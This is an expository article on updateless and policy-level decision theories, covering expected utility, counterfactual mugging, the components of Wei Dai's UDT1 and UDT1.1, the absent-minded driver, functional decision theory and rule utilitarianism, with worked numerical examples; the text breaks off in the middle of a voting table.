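# What Counts as the Utility Function in Updateless and Policy-Level Decision Theories

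## Expected utility, updating and the choice of a policy

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed on the online forum LessWrong in 2009. An agent that follows it chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The agent picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, and keeps to that policy whatever it later learns. Most statements of the theory rank policies by expected utility, which economists and philosophers developed for simpler choices. People who work on UDT disagree about whether the utility function includes everything the agent wants or only part of it.

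### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The possible outcomes are that she ends up wet, dry but burdened with the umbrella, or dry with her hands free. An outcome includes all and only the features of the world that the agent cares about for their own sake. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a LessWrong essay, makes this precise by starting with a complete description of the world, past, present and future, and keeping only the information that matters to the agent's ultimate values.

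A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. If the chance of rain is 60%, leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 60% chance of "wet" and a 40% chance of "dry, hands free". A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities. Suppose a walker's utilities are 0 for getting wet, 5 for staying dry but carrying an umbrella, and 10 for staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 for certain. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

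If the numbers are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The numbers must therefore carry more information than a ranking.

The numbers add information about risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, with a way to measure this by finding the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent likes exactly as much as the middle one. With the first set of numbers, the walker is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a fifty-fifty gamble between a soaking and a dry walk without it. With the second set, a one-in-three chance of the dry walk is enough for her. The actual chance is 40%, so she carries the umbrella under the first set and leaves it at home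 under the second.

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern built a theorem on this idea from four axioms about an agent's preferences between lotteries. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if B falls between A and C in the agent's preferences, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence, the most disputed of the four, means that if the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers a mixture of A with C to the same mixture of B with C. Whatever two options have in common should then make no difference to the choice between them.

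They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent always ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The axioms fix that function except for its zero and its unit. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 would therefore describe the first walker just as well as 0, 5 and 10, but 2, 4 and 8 would not.

The theorem starts with preferences and derives the utility function from them. Economists once treated utility as a quantity of pleasure and used it to explain preferences. In the newer theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, preference is the basic notion and the utility function is constructed to reflect it. So an agent that maximises expected utility need not be pursuing a separate quantity called utility. Nor need it be selfish, since someone who gives away most of her income can satisfy the axioms.

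Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both a unique probability function and a utility function from preferences over acts, each of which yields some outcome in every possible state of the world. On the usual interpretation, the probabilities represent what the agent believes and the utilities what it desires. Much of the argument about UDT concerns whether Savage's division between belief and desire stays the same when an agent evaluates whole policies.

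### Deciding before the evidence and after it

The walker's 60% is her prior, the probability she starts with before any observation. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what she has observed. Suppose she has a barometer that reads correctly nine times in ten, whether or not rain is coming. A falling reading raises her probability of rain to about 93%, and a steady reading lowers it to about 14%. If she updates and then chooses, she takes the umbrella on a falling reading (expected utility 5 with it, about 0.7 without) and leaves it on a steady one (5 with it, about 8.6 without).

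She could instead choose a policy before she looks at the barometer. With two readings and two actions she has four policies, and she can calculate the expected utility of each under the prior. Always taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, never taking it has 4, and taking it only when the barometer does not fall has 2.5. Taking it only when the barometer falls has the highest, 6.5, and is the same policy she would have followed by updating first.

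*Why you must maximize expected utility* ends with two ways of applying the theory over time. An agent can choose afresh at each moment, or choose once among "giant lookup tables" that specify its behaviour in every situation. The essay leaves the reader to work out whether the difference matters.

The walker's best action is the same whether or not she updates. The 6.5 is the sum of 2.9 from the cases where the barometer falls and 3.6 from those where it holds steady. What she would do on a steady reading doesn't affect her outcome on a falling one, so she can maximize the total by maximizing each part separately. Updating on a falling reading drops the second part and divides the first by the probability of that reading, and neither step changes how her actions rank.

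Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, calls the two standpoints the planning perspective and the implementation perspective. He says one might expect them to agree if the agent's basic desires stay the same, it updates by conditional probability and knows that it does, and it knows that it will choose rationally at every later point. An agent for which they disagree is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that if it could commit early, it would sometimes commit to a different choice from the one it makes when the time comes.

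Dynamic inconsistency need not come from unstable desires, although the familiar examples involve desires that shift. Ulysses wants to get home but foresees that the sirens' song will make him want to stay, so he prefers to be tied to the mast. Many people would rather have $200 in a year and a week than $100 in a year, but once the year has passed, they take the $100 instead of waiting another week for the $200.

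### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the agent's desires do not change. Omega, which the agent knows to be honest and able to predict its choices, tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would hand over the $100 on tails.

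| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth $0. Once the agent knows that the coin fell tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0. The agent therefore judges before the toss that it should pay, and after seeing tails that it should not, even though the payoffs are the same.

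The calculation treats dollars as utilities, although money usually matters less to people the more they have. If utility instead grows with the logarithm of wealth, a common way to model this effect, paying is still the better policy for anyone who owns more than about $101. Omega does not have to be infallible either. If it predicts either kind of agent correctly with probability *p*, the expected payoff of paying is 10,000*p* − 5,050 dollars higher than that of refusing, so paying is the better policy even if Omega is right only 51% of the time.

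Nesov rules out the ordinary reasons for paying, so that whether Omega gets the money depends only on what he calls "your ritual of cognition". The agent first hears of the deal after the coin has landed, so it could not have signed a contract in advance to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused, which would have made paying the $100 cheaper than refusing. It will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. Nesov even asks the reader to treat the coin as deterministic, so that on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics it lands tails in nearly every branch. The agent therefore can't justify paying by supposing that a counterpart in another branch is collecting the $10,000.

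Readers disagreed about it immediately. One commenter argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens should do X when Y happens. Another replied that the coin had already landed against him, so paying now could not raise his chance of getting $10,000. Both are right about the facts, but the first assesses the policy using the prior, while the second assesses the act using the updated probabilities.

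The agent's desires have not changed between the two assessments, since it values $10,000, $0 and −$100 exactly as before, so this is not the predicament of Ulysses. Only its probabilities have changed, through correct updating, from one half for each side of the coin to certainty of tails. Updating did the walker no harm because each of her choices affected only its own part of the sum. Here the choice on tails affects both parts, since it costs $100 in the tails part and brings in $10,000 in the heads part. Updating on tails removes the heads part, which contains the whole benefit of paying.

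The two best-known decision theories both have this problem. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory by what it would be evidence for. An agent that updates and then follows either theory will normally refuse to pay. An evidential agent that could commit itself before learning how the coin fell would commit to paying. A causal agent would too, if it could commit early enough to influence Omega's prediction.

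An updateless agent pays. It still chooses by the prior after making observations, so the heads part keeps its weight of one half even though the agent knows that heads did not happen. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from later in 2009, gives the condition for paying as 0.5 × U(−$100) + 0.5 × U(+$10,000) > 0 and raises the question of where the two 0.5s come from. The agent is now certain of tails, so the 0.5s must be the degrees of belief it had before Omega spoke.

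The best policy then depends heavily on the prior. One commenter under Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega, and a box from which No-mega emerges with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. On Nesov's figures, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Two updateless agents who value money identically could therefore face the same Omega after the same toss and act differently because they started with different values of *p*.

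One can also accept the conflict and deny that it needs fixing. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* takes up Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, on which a person at different times is not a single decision-maker. If that is right, an agent that would have committed to paying and now refuses has broken no rule of rationality. A defender of UDT has to explain why the agent should follow the earlier evaluation rather than the later one, and the explanation may depend on what the earlier evaluation measured.

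When the updateless agent hands over its $100, it maximises its average payoff across two worlds, weighted by its prior, even though it knows that one of them is unreal. This differs from both the money it will end up with and the money it can expect given what it knows. On the narrow reading, only the function that scores outcomes (here, in dollars) is the agent's goal, and averaging by the prior is part of how it reasons. On the wide reading, that function is one part of a larger goal specification, which may also determine how much the world where the coin fell heads counts.

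## The parts of an updateless agent

In his 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai describes an updateless agent as a computer program, S, and works out what it should compute. S receives an input X, a string of bits containing all the agent's memories and current sense data. It returns an output Y, which is the agent's decision. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), Tyrrell McAllister restates the design in mathematical notation and leaves out nearly all the motivation, which makes it easier to see how the parts depend on each other.

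### World-programs and their histories

Dai treats possible worlds as programs too. A world-program contains the agent if it calls S as a subroutine with some input and what it does next depends on the output. The world-program's execution history is the full record of what happens when it runs, including S's output and its consequences.

The consequences of returning Y instead of Z are then differences between histories. Some are direct, since every program that calls S with input X will receive Y. Returning Y can also have logical consequences, because a world may contain a program that always gives the same output as S, such as a copy of the agent rewritten in another programming language, or a program that always returns the first bit of S's output. S's output then makes a difference even if S never runs in that world. This is how Omega's prediction in counterfactual mugging can depend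 on what the agent would do.

An agent usually doesn't know which world it is in, so Dai gives it a list of world-programs, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and preferences about how all of them run. A utility function U represents these preferences. It takes a vector ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩, with one history for each program on the list, and returns a number. If what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in the others, its preferences are separable, and U can be a weighted sum:

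U(E₁, E₂, …) = w₁u₁(E₁) + w₂u₂(E₂) + …

Each u scores a single history. Dai describes the weights as a probability distribution over the programs, though people dispute whether they express beliefs or values. A function on whole vectors of histories can represent preferences that no weighted sum of these scores can. Suppose an agent wants a certain painting to survive in at least one world and doesn't care in how many. Saving it in a second world is worth something only if it was lost in the first, so the two worlds can't each contribute a fixed amount.

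The last component, which Dai calls the mathematical intuition, is a subroutine that assigns probabilities to the possible vectors of histories for each output the agent might give. The agent needs these estimates because, even with the complete source code of every world-program, it might be unable to work out how the programs would run, just as someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Dai did not explain how to build such a subroutine, because he regarded uncertainty about logical and mathematical facts as an open problem. He also called expected utility a placeholder for whatever turns out to be the right way to handle such uncertainty.

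### From outputs to policies

Dai's original version is now known as UDT1. To specify a UDT1 agent, as McAllister sets it out, one needs a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a set of histories that each world-program might produce, the utility function U and the mathematical intuition M. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world-programs would run as the vector E describes if the agent returned Y on receiving X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. When the agent receives X, it computes the following for every output Y, summing over all vectors E:

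EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

It then returns the output with the highest total.

UDT1 doesn't update on its input, even though X appears in the formula. M uses X only to identify which call to S the agent is deciding about. M(X, Y, E) is the probability of certain histories if S were to return Y on X, not their probability given that the agent has observed X. World-programs that never call S with X stay on the list. The agent can often leave them out of the calculation, as *Towards a New Decision Theory* points out, but only when their histories don't depend on its output in any other way. With separable preferences, leaving them out doesn't change the answer, for the same reason that updating didn't harm the walker with the barometer. The agent doesn't need to set these programs' probabilities to zero and rescale the rest.

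The revised version, UDT1.1, evaluates whole policies. McAllister adds a set of mappings from inputs to outputs, any of which the agent might turn out to be implementing, and calls a typical one f. The mathematical intuition now takes f in place of X and Y, so that M(f, E) is the probability of the histories E if the agent implemented f. The agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

for every f, again summing over all vectors E, and picks the mapping f* with the highest total. On receiving X, it returns f*(X). The calculation of f* uses no input at all, so the agent could do it once, store the result, and afterwards only look up its answers.

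The walker's list has four world-programs, one for each combination of weather and reading: rain with a falling barometer (weight 0.54), rain with a steady one (0.06), dry weather with a falling one (0.04) and dry weather with a steady one (0.36). These worlds are so simple that, for any policy, M assigns probability 1 to a single vector describing how they run, and EU(f) is the utility of that vector. For the policy of taking the umbrella only when the barometer falls, this is 0.54 × 5 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.36 × 10 = 6.5, the same value as before.

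She has only four policies to compare, but the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of possible inputs. An agent with a ten-bit input can receive 1,024 different inputs, and if it answers each with yes or no, it has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. Dai described an exhaustive search to keep things simple, but expected a real agent to do something cleverer. When the set of policies is infinite, there may be no best one. For example, if an agent can name any whole number and get that many dollars, every policy is worse than some other. So the formula is better read as a definition of the best policy, where there is one, than as a method for finding it.

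### Two copies that must choose differently

Dai at first assumed that an agent which chose the best output for each input would follow the best policy. In 2010 he found an apparent counterexample and introduced UDT1.1 to deal with it.

Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy learns its own number and must choose A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. If they choose the same letter, neither gets anything. Both copies run the same program and have the same preferences, which we can take to be for as large a total as possible. There are four policies:

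| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Suppose copy 1 runs UDT1. To evaluate A, it needs to predict what copy 2 will output if copy 1 outputs A. Since the copies run the same program, M might treat their outputs as always matching. Then A and B both lead to $0, and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

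M might instead treat the outputs as always opposite. Then A and B both lead to a total of $20, so copy 1 is again indifferent and might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing. The same happens if M gives even odds to matching and opposite outputs, because A and B are then worth $10 each and the copies break the tie in the same way. If each tossed a coin, they would differ half the time and average a total of $10, half of what either good policy guarantees.

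UDT1 can solve the problem if M is chosen to fit it. Suppose M assigns probability 1 to copy 1 outputting A whatever copy 2 does, and to copy 2 outputting B whatever copy 1 does. Copy 1 then expects a total of $20 from A and nothing from B, and copy 2 expects the reverse. They choose A and B, and both predictions come true. This M is allowed, because McAllister requires only that its values be nonnegative and add up to 1.

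Whoever wrote this M had to know the solution first. By the same method, one could write an M that makes the agent choose badly in any given problem. Also, nothing in the set-up favours this M over its mirror image, in which copy 1 outputs B and copy 2 outputs A. A general-purpose mathematical intuition would have to find some difference between the two inputs that made one arrangement more likely than the other, and Dai could see nothing in UDT1 that would supply such a difference.

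UDT1.1 compares the four policies in the table directly. The last two tie, so it also needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking whichever comes first in its list, but here the rule selects a complete policy. Both copies apply the rule to the same list, so both choose "A on input 1, B on input 2". Each copy then looks up its own input in that policy, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

Dai called this fix straightforward only for agents with the same source code and the same preferences. Two agents built differently might list the policies in different orders, so that one follows the third policy in the table while the other follows the fourth. Both policies are among the best, but if copy 1 follows one and copy 2 follows the other, they can choose the same letter and win nothing.

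In this problem, U and M don't fully determine what the agent does. Its choice between the last two policies depends on the order in which its program happens to list them. It would be strange to count that order among the agent's goals, since the agent is indifferent between the two policies.

### What each part depends on

The components of UDT1.1 differ in what information they take:

| Part | Takes | Returns |
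|---|---|---|
| Mathematical intuition M | A policy and a vector of histories | The probability of those histories under that policy |
| Utility function U | A vector of histories | A number |
| Maximisation | The expected utility of every policy | The best policy, f* |
| Best policy f* | An input | An output |

U takes neither the observation nor the policy as an argument. The choice of output affects the sum through the probability, which Dai writes as P_Y in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A different output gives a different distribution over histories, while the utility of each vector of histories stays the same. One reader asked how the output could affect the sum at all, since Dai had written both the probability and the utility as functions of the histories. McAllister's notation makes the dependence explicit by including the output, or the whole policy, among the arguments of M.

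A policy can therefore affect expected utility only by changing the probabilities of histories. If two policies lead to the same histories in every world-program, the agent must be indifferent between them. The agent can still care about its own conduct, because the histories record what S returned and U can subtract something for each lie. If a world-program contains a predictor that works out whether the agent would lie, that calculation is also part of the history, so U can depend on it. But U can't penalise a readiness to lie on an input that no world-program supplies or simulates, because that readiness doesn't affect any history.

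U also doesn't change as observations come in. In UDT1.1, M doesn't change either, and only the last row of the table takes an input. This may make it hard to see how such an agent could learn anything.

### Learning without updating

Dai answers this with an example about an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. A prediction of 0.5 scores −1 either way, a prediction of 0.25 scores −2 if the ball is red, and complete confidence in the right colour scores 0. S receives the colours drawn so far as its input. The agent aims to maximize its average total score across all possible orders of the ten balls.

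Only the colours matter, so these orders reduce to 252 colour sequences, all equally common. Consider what the agent should answer after two reds. Of the 252 sequences, 56 begin with two reds. The third ball is red in 21 of these and white in the other 35. If the policy's answer to the input "red, red" is *q*, that answer contributes

21 log *q* + 35 log(1 − *q*)

to the sum of the scores over all 252 sequences. The expression is largest when *q* is 21/56, or 3/8. Three of the eight balls left in the urn are red, so 3/8 is also the probability that an ordinary Bayesian would reach by updating on the two reds.

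The updateless agent reached it without updating, keeping all 252 sequences at their original weights. The 196 sequences that don't begin with two reds didn't affect *q* because none of them calls S with the input "red, red", so the answer to that input doesn't change their scores.

The same reasoning applies to every other input, so the best policy always returns the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In Dai's sample run, the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red and then white three times. The agent's predictions are 0.5, 0.44, 0.375, 0.43, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and then three zeros, because no red balls are left. Its total score is about −7.98. Any other order would give the same score, because the probabilities the agent assigns to the colours that appear always multiply to 1/252. An agent that ignored the draws and answered 0.5 every time would score −10.

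Dai suggests that S could find this policy by deduction. S could also use brute force to come close, generating random functions from past draws to predictions, computing the average score of each and keeping the best. This search is over whole policies, as in the later UDT1.1.

U, M and the weights stay the same as the balls come out. The agent only looks up a different entry in f*, and what it has learned shows in how the entries differ. Someone who saw only its predictions could not tell it apart from an agent that updates, but the two act differently in cases like counterfactual mugging.

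### Which of the parts are goals

McAllister lists everything one must specify to have a UDT agent but doesn't identify any of it as the agent's goals. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes that the programmer codes S with a vector of programs "that it cares about" and a utility function that defines its preferences about how they run. On that description, the list of worlds also describes part of what the agent cares about, even though only U is called the utility function. U can't be defined without that list, because it takes one history for each world. When preferences are separable, U also includes the weights on the worlds.

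M affects the choice as much as U does, though it looks more like a part of the agent's reasoning, and the formalism puts few limits on it. According to *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, M in UDT1.1 can use either logical counterfactuals or conditional probabilities. With logical counterfactuals, M(f, E) is the probability that E would come about if the agent's program implemented f. With conditional probabilities, it is the probability of E given that the program does implement f. Agents with the same list and the same U could rank policies differently because they use different versions of M.

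An agent's behaviour may not reveal which part is responsible for it. Suppose an updateless agent refuses to pay Omega $100. Its U might give no weight to the world where the coin fell heads, or U might weight both worlds equally while M represents Omega's prediction as unrelated to what the agent would do. The refusal alone wouldn't show whether the agent had unusual preferences or a poor estimate of Omega's abilities.

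Readers of Dai's post argued about a similar case, Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to also take a second box containing $1,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both and usually ends up with $1,000. One commenter proposed that whenever an agent makes a mistake, we can reinterpret the agent as having preferred that result in that case, since the line between an algorithm and a preference is strictly speaking arbitrary. Another objected that such a "preference" would have to mention the exact details of the path to the outcome, including the decision algorithm itself, and that if we allow this, we could just as well attribute preferences to ripples in a pond. He thought it clearer to say that the agent wants money and loses.

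His objection relies on simplicity. Where possible, we should attribute to an agent a simple preference over outcomes and explain the rest of its behavior by how it reasons. This works well for Newcomb's problem, where the alternative is to say that the agent prefers $1,000 to $1 million under special conditions. It helps less with the agent that refuses to pay Omega, because "it gives no weight to the heads world" is about as simple as "it thinks Omega's prediction has nothing to do with its choice".

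## What other policy-level theories take utility to be

Decades before Dai's post, game theorists modeled players as choosing complete strategies before play, and moral philosophers have long argued over whether to judge single acts or the rules behind them. The preferred version of functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, also ranks policies. All of these theories score a plan by expected utility, but they sometimes differ in whose utility they use and what they assign it to.

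### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads to his house (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel at the end of the road (payoff 1). He knows he is absent-minded and that, when he reaches an exit, he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so his plan must be the same for both.

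A plan to exit pays 0 and a plan to continue pays 1, so without some element of chance he can't get home at all. Tossing a coin at each intersection gives him 1.25 on average. More generally, if he continues with probability *p* each time, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

which is largest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

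The driver varies *p*, while the road, the payoffs and his bad memory stay fixed. In Piccione and Rubinstein's model, the utility function assigns a number to each terminal history, meaning a complete sequence of moves. This problem has three terminal histories, and none of them includes *p*. A driver who planned to continue with probability 2/3 and another who planned to continue for certain both get 1 if they end up at the motel. *p* affects only how likely each history is, just as a policy in UDT1.1 affects expected utility only through the mathematical intuition.

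The case is famous because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan. Suppose he has ruled out randomising and plans to continue at every intersection. When he reaches one, he may think he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting then has an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1. Yet his preferences haven't changed, and he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection.

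Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. On the plan with *p* = 2/3, he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so 3/5 of the intersections he sees are first ones. If he takes 3/5 as the probability that he is at the first, and reconsiders *p* for the rest of the trip, his expected payoff becomes

(3/5)(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (2/5)(4 − 3*p*)

which is largest at *p* = 1/3. The only value of *p* that he would not want to revise in this way is 4/9. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 he could have had.

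Both calculations use the same payoffs of 0, 4 and 1, but the second counts what the driver does at the second intersection twice, once as something he will do after passing the first and once as something he may be doing now. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ but are not inconsistent.

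Piccione and Rubinstein themselves give one way of reconciling the two stages. At each intersection, the driver decides only what to do now and assumes that he will keep to *p* = 2/3 if he has to choose again. Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing from the first intersection is worth 2, since he will then get home a third of the time and reach the motel otherwise. Continuing from the second is worth 1, so continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5 overall. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. The value of 8/5 is higher than the 4/3 he calculated in the bar because it is an average over intersections, which counts trips that reach the second intersection twice, and those trips have higher payoffs.

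They prove that every optimal plan passes this test, but do not claim to have resolved the paradox. They also consider solving it by giving up maximising expected utility at such intersections. In Savage's theory, a state of the world doesn't depend on the agent's act, but whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he did at the first.

### Agreement between the plan and the choice on the road

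Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied which combinations of beliefs and decision theory let an agent stick to its best plan. Two ways of forming beliefs are named after answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without remembering any earlier awakening. Thirders count awakenings and give heads a probability of 1/3, while halvers keep it at 1/2. The driver who reached 3/5 was counting intersections, as a thirder would. A double halver would give the three complete trips the same probabilities as in the bar, since every trip passes at least one intersection.

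The agent also needs a view about what its present choice changes. On the causal view, exiting now doesn't change what it does at the other intersection, while on the evidential view, it does the same thing there as it does now.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) restates a result from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022). If a plan is the best one beforehand, neither an evidential double halver nor a causal thirder will ever want to change it at a decision point. For the driver, the evidential double halver again maximises 4*p* − 3*p*², and the causal thirder finds that exiting and continuing tie at 8/5.

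Other pairings can go wrong. The driver who wanted to revise his plan to *p* = 1/3 was combining evidential reasoning with thirding. Halving can also fail if the agent treats each choice in isolation, as in a bet from Piccione and Rubinstein. A coin sends the agent to a decision point once on heads and twice on tails, and each time it can accept a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A halver who considers one bet at a time accepts, and so wins $1.10 or loses $2 with equal probability. An evidential halver counts both losses on tails, gets ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 2 = −$0.45, and refuses. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* still defends combining evidential reasoning with thirding, against objections that include diachronic Dutch books, which are sets of bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss.

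The converse of this result does not hold. An agent might choose left or right, forget, and choose again, with a payoff of 2 for two rights, 1 for two lefts and 0 otherwise. If it expects to choose left on the other occasion, it should choose left now, so it also has no reason to change from the inferior plan of two lefts. In Tewolde and colleagues' main example, the best plan is worth 1.25, but an evidential double halver can get stuck on a plan worth 1 and a causal thirder on one worth 0. UDT1 had a similar problem with the two copies that needed to give different answers. In both cases the agent can have the right utility function and still miss the best policy, because it considers changing only one choice at a time.

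*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defends judging an agent's choices by their effect on the expected utility of the whole game, calculated before play starts, particularly for AI systems and teams. One technical reason is that a decision point the agent never reaches under its plan makes no difference to that expected utility, whereas an agent that evaluates its choices at each decision point would need beliefs even for points it was certain not to reach. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, require more. Players commit to strategies before play, but those strategies must remain optimal even at points the players don't expect to reach.

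*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers whether a causal agent could take one box in Newcomb's problem for a similar reason. The predictor might simulate the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. If it gives probability *q* to being simulated, taking one box has an expected gain of *q* × $1,000,000, from causing the predictor to fill the closed box, and an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × $1,000, from leaving the second box. One-boxing is better when *q* exceeds 1/1,001. This only works if the simulated agent cares about money that the real one will receive, because a simulation that wanted money for itself would have nothing to gain.

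### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that several things in the world may compute, including a predictor. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) picks its action by the formula

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the utility of the outcome. The "do" on the right sets the output of the agent's decision function to *a*, recalculates everything that depends on that output, and leaves everything else unchanged. The agent chooses the *a* that gives the highest expected V. An observation changes which output the agent is choosing, much as the input X in UDT1 identifies a call to the agent's program.

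Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. If the function's output is "one box", the closed box is almost certainly full and the expected payoff is $990,000. If the output is "two boxes", the expected payoff is $11,000. A causal agent instead varies only its physical act and holds the prediction fixed, so it finds that taking two boxes is always worth $1,000 more. Both agents give the same value to every combination of boxes and contents, but disagree about what would happen if they chose differently. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the philosopher James Joyce's view that decision theories aren't "competing theories of value".

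This fits the narrow reading of the utility function. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make the same division. They assume preferences that satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but add that the problems of decision theory arise however one encodes preferences.

The formula chooses an action, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that compares whole policies and then applies the best one to the observation. They write the simpler version because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in some problems with several agents, such as the one with the two copies that must choose different letters. The policy version still scores outcomes with the same V and changes only the agent's options, from single actions to whole policies.

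Blackmail tests whether FDT gives the policy itself any value. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who demands $1,000 to stop a program that will do $1 million of damage to the agent, and who runs the program only after predicting that the agent will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, an FDT agent refuses, because refusing costs $900 on average and an agent that pays always loses $1,000. If the error rate is above 0.1%, refusing costs more than paying, and the agent pays because its V contains no reward for refusing in itself.

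### When the algorithm affects the payoff

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals only in what they call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards anyone who will take one box, whatever their reasons. A problem in which a mind reader gives $1 million to followers of evidential decision theory is unfair because the reward depends on the agent's algorithm, so no choice an FDT agent makes in that problem can earn the money.

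They have no formal definition of fairness, and a rule that mentions only behaviour can still target one type of agent. If someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and fines everyone who acts as the copy does, the FDT agent always pays the fine, while agents that reason differently may avoid it.

An unfair problem can make the same policy worth different amounts to different agents without changing the utility function. Suppose two agents, one evidential and one FDT, want only money, and Newcomb's predictor fills the closed box only for agents that will take one box and also follow evidential decision theory. The evidential agent takes one box and gets $1 million. The FDT agent's closed box is empty whatever it does, so taking one box would get it nothing, and its best policy is to take both boxes and collect $1,000.

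A policy then has no definite payoff until one specifies the algorithm that carries it out. UDT1.1's mathematical intuition takes a policy as its argument, which isn't enough here because two programs can implement the same policy and receive different treatment. The agent would have to compare programs instead. Utility could still depend on outcomes alone, but ranking policies would require referring to how the agent reasons.

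The same difficulty arises if the agent cares directly about its algorithm. An execution history might record how the program S computed its answer, and U could penalise slow or ugly computations. Two programs that return the same output on every input could then differ in utility even if nobody else inspected them.

### A rule for everyone

Rule utilitarianism applies policy choice to a whole society. In the economist John Harsanyi's 1977 version, all agents adopt the joint rule with the highest expected social utility. They hold the circumstances fixed and compare how well things would go for everybody if everyone followed each rule.

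Take three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, who can vote for a measure that needs two votes to pass. It is worth 4 to each of them, and voting costs the voter 1. If social utility is the total of their payoffs, it depends on the number of votes as follows:

| Votes | Measure passes | Social utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 |
| 1 | No | −1 |
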